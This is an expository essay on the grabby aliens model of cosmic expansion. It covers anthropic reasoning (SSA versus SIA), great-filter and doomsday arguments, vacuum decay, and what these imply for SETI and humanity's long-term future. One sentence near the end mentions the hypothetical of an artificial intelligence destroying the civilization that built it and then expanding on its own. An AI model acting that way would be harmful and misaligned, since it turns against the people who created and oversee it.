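Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. They give detailed figures for two scenarios, shown here as the 1st, 25th and 75th percentiles among grabby civilizations:

| | Half light speed, n = 6 | Three-quarters light speed, n = 12 |
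|---|---|---|
| Date of origin (Gyr) | 9.0, 15.3, 21.2 | 10.2, 13.5, 16.0 |
| Wait until the first meeting (Gyr) | 0.02, 0.49, 2.2 | 0.006, 0.19, 0.88 |
| Wait until another comes into view (Gyr) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.43 |

In the slower scenario, today falls in the earliest quarter of origins. Humans are still somewhat early because Hanson and colleagues match our date only to civilizations that see an empty sky, which tend to appear before the others. The higher power in the second scenario puts the origins closer together, which shortens the wait for a meeting.

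The last row is evidence against the slower scenario. At half light speed, at least three-quarters of grabby civilizations can see another one as soon as they arise, but we see none.

### Our date is an input

The grabby aliens model is fitted to our early date and does not predict it. Overcoming Bias' *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* explains that each of the model's three parameters comes from one fact: the speed from the empty sky, the time constant from our early date, and the power from the time left for life on Earth. No fact is left over to test the result. If humans had appeared at 100 Gyr, the same procedure would have fitted just as well, with a lower birth rate. The fit therefore can't support the claim in the press release *Grabby Aliens* (2021) that "we actually have enough data to say that aliens really are out there."

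The deadline can fall near today without a finely tuned birth rate. Hanson and colleagues approximate cosmic expansion by a rule that ignores its recent acceleration. Under that rule, the average number of waves that reach a point is proportional to the birth rate times t^(n+1), so the deadline, the date at which space fills, varies as the birth rate to the power −1/(n + 1). With n = 6, a birth rate ten million times lower makes the deadline only ten times later. Birth rates spanning about four powers of ten all put the deadline within a factor of two of today.

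If you thought, before considering our date, that the birth rate could lie anywhere across 40 powers of ten, you would have given a deadline this close to today a chance of about 10%. By comparison, if planets stay habitable for over a trillion years and there is no deadline, the chance that humans would appear this early is less than 1%. But if planets stay habitable for only 10 Gyr, humans already fall near the 10th percentile without any aliens, so a deadline explains almost nothing more. Our date is therefore only as strong a reason to believe in grabby aliens as the evidence for long-lived habitable planets allows.

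### The yellow star

A deadline applies to the planets of every star, so it can explain when we appeared but not why we orbit a yellow star. Kipping tested this in 2025 with a cutoff, a single date after which no observers can arise anywhere in the universe. The base-10 logarithm of the evidence (how probable the data are under a hypothesis, averaged over its adjustable quantities) is −3.26 for the cutoff and −1.42 for the hypothesis that red dwarfs are barren. The difference of 1.84 means the data favor barren red dwarfs over the cutoff by a factor of about 70. The data still favor the cutoff over luck by about 23 to 1, because the cutoff helps explain when we appeared.

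Kipping's cutoff is a crude substitute for the grabby-aliens model. The cutoff is a single date, treated as a free parameter, whereas the model's deadline depends on how often civilizations arise and varies by place, because frontiers arrive at different times. Kipping also counts habitable time and includes no hard steps. The data limit the cutoff only to before 310 Gyr, while the deadlines in the fitted grabby-aliens model come much sooner. The factor of 70 is therefore a poor measure of how well grabby aliens explain when we appeared.

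The test is fair regarding our star, since no version of the deadline favors yellow stars. But a deadline near today removes the advantage red dwarfs get from their long lives, which brings the odds of a Sun-like star close to 1 in 6, an unsurprising figure. The model would have a more serious problem if red dwarfs turn out to be barren, because our early appearance would no longer be a strong puzzle and the main reason to posit grabby aliens would disappear.

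### Must expansion be visible, steady and exclusive?

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that advanced civilizations would probably spread through small, low-power machines. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed could cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years and would give off little waste heat. If so, the absence of a visible frontier would be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding.

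The deadline can hold despite this objection. If we would notice living inside an occupied region but can't recognize one from afar, the objection undermines only Hanson and colleagues' estimate of the expansion speed, and expansion could be slower. Astronomers might then find faint circular borders between occupied and empty space. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) also notes that searches of distant galaxies could in principle test the idea.

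The deadline exists only if expanding civilizations prevent new ones from arising in the space they occupy. Ivliev expects quiet expanders to avoid interfering with living worlds, so new civilizations could keep arising among them. Hanson and colleagues allow for civilizations that arise inside occupied space but don't count them, because those civilizations would see that others were there first. The model therefore explains why observers who see an empty sky are early, but not why we are among those observers when occupied space could hold many more.

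Hanson and colleagues base their assumption of steady expansion on species and cultures on Earth, which tend to spread into empty territory when they can, and argue that local halts average out over large distances. This is a long extrapolation, since nothing on Earth has expanded for a billion years. But the result holds even if most civilizations never expand, as long as a few keep expanding. The deadline would come later if frontiers stopped for good, or if civilizations died out and left their space empty.

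### Deadlines without hard steps, or without aliens

Space can fill quickly even if evolution contains no hard steps. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, assumes that each galaxy has a constant chance per unit of time of starting an expansion wave, and that occupied regions produce no more observers like us. Those regions need not look different from afar. If waves travel at a tenth of light speed and could begin when the universe was 4.5 Gyr old, one origin per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by now. Near light speed, one per billion is enough. The empty share falls exponentially with the rate of origins, so ten times as many origins would fill 99.9% of the universe.

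Objections to hard steps, such as those of Mills and colleagues, therefore do not rule out a deadline, but they make one less necessary, because the timing of our appearance is unremarkable if observers arise on a fixed schedule. Kipping's calculation covers only the time up to the present and does not estimate how early we are.

A natural catastrophe could also set the deadline. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and if it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy space could form and spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, showed that this process, called vacuum decay, has the same selection effect. They multiplied the distribution of planet formation dates by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time before destruction, so a shorter τ means that surviving observers live on planets that formed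 earlier. Earth formed 9.1 Gyr after the Big Bang, too late to fit a very short τ, so they ruled out values below 2.5 Gyr with 95% confidence.

That limit allows a decay soon enough to explain human earliness. *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* argues that the universe will more likely than not decay within the next 19 billion years, because otherwise observers formed by chance fluctuations of empty space would vastly outnumber ordinary ones. The argument is speculative, but a decay that soon would prevent later life from arising around red dwarfs, which last trillions of years, just as expanding aliens would. A bubble of decay moving at light speed would arrive without warning, whereas a civilization expanding more slowly could be visible before it arrived.

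## What the puzzle implies for filters and the long-term future

Whether our early date needs an explanation, such as a deadline, depends on how we count observers. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) treats us as a random draw from the reference class, and the self-indication assumption (SIA) also weights each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies.

### How much our date tells us

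In a simple example, two possible universes seem equally likely before we consider our date. Both have 10 civilizations in our situation, arising around now near yellow stars, but the larger universe also has 10,000 that arise much later around red dwarfs. Under SSA, with every civilization in the reference class, our chance of being in our situation is 10 in 10 in the smaller universe and 10 in 10,010 in the larger one. Our date therefore favors the smaller universe by about 1,000 to 1. SIA first favors the larger universe by 10,010 to 10, which exactly cancels that advantage. Under SIA, only the number of civilizations in our situation matters, and both universes have 10.

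Anyone who accepts SIA therefore can't use our early date as evidence for barren red dwarfs, short windows or grabby aliens. Kipping partly concedes this in *Solar Hegemony*, noting that a strong enough prior for populous universes could overwhelm the Bayes factor of 1,597 against luck. He calls such priors dogmatic because almost no observation could shift them. That criticism is fair for a fixed preference for populous universes, but SIA's preference is only as large as the penalty it cancels. In Kipping's model, the likelihood is the share of all habitable seats that match our date and star. Multiplying it by the total number of seats gives the number of seats like ours, which is the same whether or not red dwarfs are barren. The factor of 1,597 becomes 1, but telescope evidence about red-dwarf atmospheres would count as much as before.

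Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, applied both assumptions to a model with eight uncertain quantities. Under SIA, many grabby civilizations will almost certainly arise within our future reach. Under SSA, there is about an 85% chance that none will, because the easier way to make us typical is to suppose that planets of long-lived stars are barren. If we were certain that those planets could support advanced life, SSA would favor grabby aliens too.

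Cook also accuses Hanson and colleagues of switching reference classes. They estimate the number of hard steps from the time left on Earth by treating us as typical of observers on planets that stay habitable for about 5 Gyr. Within that class, we are not especially early, since nearly all such observers appear within the next 50 Gyr or so. But they conclude that we are early by comparing us with observers on all planets, including those that stay habitable for trillions of years. In that larger class, many hard steps would make us very atypical, so our date is evidence for fewer steps. After Hanson replied, Cook stood by the objection but conceded that the difficulty of particular evolutionary steps is a separate reason to expect several hard ones, which supports the premise of hard steps but not the estimate from the time remaining.

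A deadline may also raise our typicality less than it seems to. Suppose that space fills at 20 Gyr and that some long-lived planets have been habitable since 5 Gyr. Those planets have a 15 Gyr window, three times Earth's, so with six hard steps each is 3⁶, or 729, times as likely as Earth to produce observers. The advantage shrinks if long-lived planets became habitable later, as Hanson and colleagues assume most did, but a planet that became habitable at 10 Gyr would still have twice Earth's window and 64 times its chance.

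### Why aren't we grabby?

In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Barta (2023) uses the typicality assumption to argue against the grabby-aliens model. If grabby civilizations fill the universe, most observers should belong to them, just as most would live around red dwarfs without them. The model replaces one large population of later observers with another, so we are still early.

Hanson and colleagues can reply that the descendants of an expanding civilization fall outside the reference class, which contains only civilizations that arise independently in empty space. Barta objects that if we may exclude grabby observers because we know we aren't among them, we may exclude red-dwarf observers for the same reason, and then there is no puzzle. The reply has a rationale, since the question is when civilizations originate, and a colony is not a new origin. But no rule in SSA makes this the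 right question. Barta also considers grabby civilizations that consist of machines without consciousness, which would occupy space but add no observers.

The choice of reference class made little difference in Cook's calculation. With a middling prior for how easily life arises, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe was 85% when the reference class excluded grabby observers and 89% when it included them.

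### Filters and dates

The great filter is whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter becomes a lasting, expanding civilization. It may lie behind us, for example in the origin of life, or ahead of us, in whatever destroys or confines civilizations like ours. In the 2010 post *Beware future filters*, Hanson estimates that even if only a tenth of the filter remains, measured in powers of ten, we have less than a 1% chance of starting a wave of expansion. For example, if the whole filter stops all but one star in 10²⁰, a tenth of it is two powers of ten, which leaves a 1 in 100 chance of getting through.

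Even if civilizations don't last, a filter that ends them at the same rate in every era can't explain our early date. In the larger universe above, 10 civilizations reach our stage around now and 10,000 reach it later. If disaster then destroys 99% of them, the same numbers will still have reached our stage. If we count individual people instead of civilizations, the disaster shortens early and late histories alike, so the early share is still about 1 in 1,000. An obstacle before our stage that blocks nine planets in ten leaves 1 civilization now and 1,000 later, which is the same share. A universal deadline does change the share, because it removes the 10,000 later civilizations but not the 10 early ones. As Barta points out, an asteroid or a nuclear war on one planet doesn't stop civilizations from arising on others.

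A late filter weakens the grabby-aliens explanation, because fewer expanding civilizations would take longer to fill space. The effect is small, since the time they take depends only weakly on how often they arise.

Whitmire (2017), in *Implication of our technological species being first and early*, infers a late filter from earliness, but "early" there means that we are only about a century into our technological history, not that we appeared early in cosmic time. "First" means that we are the first technological species on our planet. If we are typical of the technological species that exist, most must also be young, which suggests that they die soon after developing technology. If their planets usually recovered and produced successors, being first would be less typical, so Whitmire (2018) infers that the typical species perishes together with its biosphere.

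This argument also fails under SIA, because only the number of species in their first technological century matters, and that number is the same whether they go on to last a thousand years or a billion. The principle behind the argument also gives surprising results elsewhere. Whitmire (2020), in *The Habitability of Large Elliptical Galaxies*, uses it to argue that red dwarfs are unlikely to host technological life, but also finds that our being in the Milky Way conflicts with the principle if large elliptical galaxies hold significantly more habitable planets than disk galaxies like ours.

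### SIA's own doomsday argument

SIA blocks the usual arguments that infer doom from our being typical, but Katja Grace showed in *SIA doomsday* (2010) that it produces another argument for doom. Grace imagines three equally likely worlds, each with three planets and three stages of development. In each world, one planet completes every stage and the filter stops the other two, at a stage that differs from world to world.

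| Where the filter lies | Planets reaching simple life | Planets reaching our stage | Planets reaching expansion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between life and our stage | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

SIA weights the worlds by their totals, 3 : 5 : 7. We then learn that we are at the middle stage, which multiplies those weights by 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 and leaves 1 : 1 : 3. The chance that the filter lies ahead rises from one in three to three in five. With a realistic number of planets instead of three, a filter ahead would be close to certain.

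*SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the filter depend on time, and that we know roughly how old the universe is. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, include that date in their calculation and still reach a pessimistic result. They let civilizations at our stage appear at a rate γ, of which a fraction q go on to expand at v times the speed of light. The number that arise today in empty space is proportional to

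γ e^(−γqv³s)

where s is a constant that adds up the places and times from which light could have reached us, weighted by how readily civilizations arose there. The factor γ counts civilizations like ours, and the exponential is the share of space that expanders have left empty. Because nobody knows γ to within many powers of ten, Olson and Ord give each power of ten equal prior weight, which means a prior proportional to 1/γ. Multiplying by that prior and integrating over γ leaves 1/(qv³s). SIA thus divides our prior probability for each value of q by q, and our prior for each value of v by v³. If civilizations are ten times less likely to expand, the universe has room for ten times as many like ours.

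The shift in beliefs about expansion speed is drastic. Someone who began with even odds between expansion at 10% and at 90% of light speed would end up about 99.9% sure of the slower one, because the odds shift by a factor of 9³, or 729. The shift in q depends on how low a value one considered possible beforehand. Olson and Ord show that this shift applies separately to every independent hurdle, including survival. Someone who began with even odds between a 90% and a 50% chance that a civilization like ours survives would raise their credence in the 50% figure only to 64%. If they had begun with even odds between 90% and 0.1%, they would now be 99.9% sure of the lower figure.

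Olson and Ord propose to test this reasoning with spacecraft. They argue that if very fast travel looks increasingly practical, that would discredit both SIA's prediction of low speeds and its pessimism about survival. But they also show that if a perfect survey of the sky finds no expanders, the shift in v disappears, because slow expanders would have been easy to see, while the shift in q remains. So if Hanson and colleagues are right that we would already have noticed grabby civilizations, SIA no longer predicts low speeds. Its pessimism about survival would remain, and fast spacecraft could not test it. Only a successful expansion by our own descendants would reverse that pessimism, and that would come too late to be a useful guide.

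A low q also doesn't mean that every danger is greater. Cook notes that an artificial intelligence could destroy the civilization that built it and then expand on its own. That outcome would count toward q as a success.

The strongest challenge to SIA's doomsday argument is the possibility of simulated observers. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that the conclusion reverses if surviving civilizations can create huge numbers of simulated observers like us, because SIA then favors universes where many civilizations survive. Cook found the same reversal when the model included simulations. A reader of Cook's post replied that this is little comfort, because we would then almost certainly be in a simulation, which might not last long.

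### A universe about half full

Kipping applies SIA to the same kind of universe in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, but assumes that civilizations like ours arise in proportion to λ, the rate at which expansion waves start. The number of observers in empty regions today is then proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k is a constant set by the waves' speed and the time available. This number peaks at kλ = 1, when waves have filled 1 − 1/e of the universe, or about 63%, because few observers arise at a lower λ and less empty space remains at a higher one.

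This is the peak of the weighting, not a forecast. If each power of ten of λ gets equal prior weight, as Olson and Ord assume for their rate, every filled share between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

Kipping also points out that SIA supports expansion waves for a reason unrelated to how early we appeared. Without such waves, SIA favors a universe crowded with civilizations, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of any sign of them. Expansion waves are one possible way to resolve this conflict, because they could stop observers from arising in most places. This explains why Cook finds that SIA strongly favors grabby aliens even though it makes our earliness irrelevant.

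### Hope for humanity against hope for SETI

Hanson and colleagues define R as the number of non-grabby civilizations for each one that gives rise to a grabby civilization. If we are typical, our own chance of becoming grabby is 1/R. The model fixes how common grabby civilizations are, so a larger R means more non-grabby ones for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) to find. When one of the researchers polled people on Twitter about humanity's chance of becoming grabby, the median answer corresponded to an R of about 2.5, or a 40% chance. For six hard steps, the table compares the R needed to expect one other civilization with what the poll's answer would imply.

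| Where the other civilization would be | R needed to expect one | Expected number if R is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Active on our past light cone | Over 1,000 | Under 1 in 400 |
| In our galaxy at any time so far | Over 10,000 | Under 1 in 4,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now | Over 10 million | Under 1 in 4 million |

Our past light cone consists of the places and times whose light is reaching us now. The figures for active civilizations assume that each civilization lasts a million years. If each lasts only 100,000 years, R must be ten times higher.

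The galactic threshold follows roughly from how rare grabby civilizations are in the model. If there is one for every 10 million average galaxies, and the Milky Way has as many stars as 1,000 average galaxies, the chance of one originating here is about 1 in 10,000. There would have to be about 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one for us to expect one quiet civilization here.

Within this model, a great human future and a nearby alien signal are therefore unlikely to go together. Detecting an ordinary million-year civilization elsewhere in the Milky Way today would suggest that fewer than one in 10 million civilizations at our stage ever expand. We might have good reasons not to expand, but Hanson and colleagues note that many ways to remain non-grabby involve extinction or permanent limits. A detection would be less discouraging if beacons keep working long after their builders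 die, because it would then imply fewer civilizations. A detection could also mean that the model is wrong, for instance because nobody expands and no deadline exists.

SIA favors larger values of R in proportion to R, so it makes finding aliens more likely and our own expansion less likely. This is Olson and Ord's result for q in another form.

### How much room our descendants would have

Hanson and colleagues estimate that, if grabby aliens explain why we appear so early, each grabby civilization will end up with between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies. If our descendants expanded, they would meet another grabby civilization within about 2 billion years. In one scenario that fits Cook's evidence especially well, a civilization from Earth would hold about 0.1% of the region that light leaving here could ever reach.

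Barren red dwarfs imply no such limit, and neither do short windows. Other civilizations might still exist, but our early date would give no reason to expect them soon. The main known limit would be the accelerating expansion of the universe, which leaves only about 4.5% of the observable universe's volume within our reach, according to figures that Cook takes from Ord. Planets around red dwarfs that could never produce life might still be useful to settlers, and their stars would shine for trillions of years.

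If intelligent life evolves reliably, as Mills and colleagues propose, we would have many peers unless suitable planets are extremely rare. The silence would also be much more worrying. By Kipping's 2026 estimate, waves of expansion moving at a tenth of light speed would already fill half the universe if civilizations had started them at just one star in 10¹⁷. If one star in a thousand has produced a civilization, at most about one civilization in 10¹⁴ can have started such a wave, or more than half of space would already be filled. Our own prospects of expanding would be far worse than under the grabby-aliens model, whether because expansion is impossible, civilizations die or nearly all of them choose to stay home.

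If we appeared early only by chance and no one else is expanding, most civilizations have yet to arise. Our descendants could then spread through space, leaving other civilizations able to arise only in places our descendants had not yet reached.

The puzzle is unlikely to matter soon for contact with aliens. In Cook's well-fitting world, the chance that light from a grabby civilization reaches us within the next century is about 1 in 20 million. But the puzzle affects the stakes of human survival. If nobody else will come, our extinction could leave billions of galaxies unused. If grabby civilizations exist, they will use most of those galaxies anyway, and the loss from our extinction depends on how closely their values resemble ours.

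Cook prefers to ask which universe we should act as if we are in, because a choice matters more in a universe where more people like us are making it. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare should then act as if other grabby civilizations almost certainly exist, with around 40 in a volume the size of the region we can affect. Someone who cares about average welfare should instead act as if there are probably none, because one civilization among many can barely change the average. Large gains from trade between civilizations could reverse that advice.
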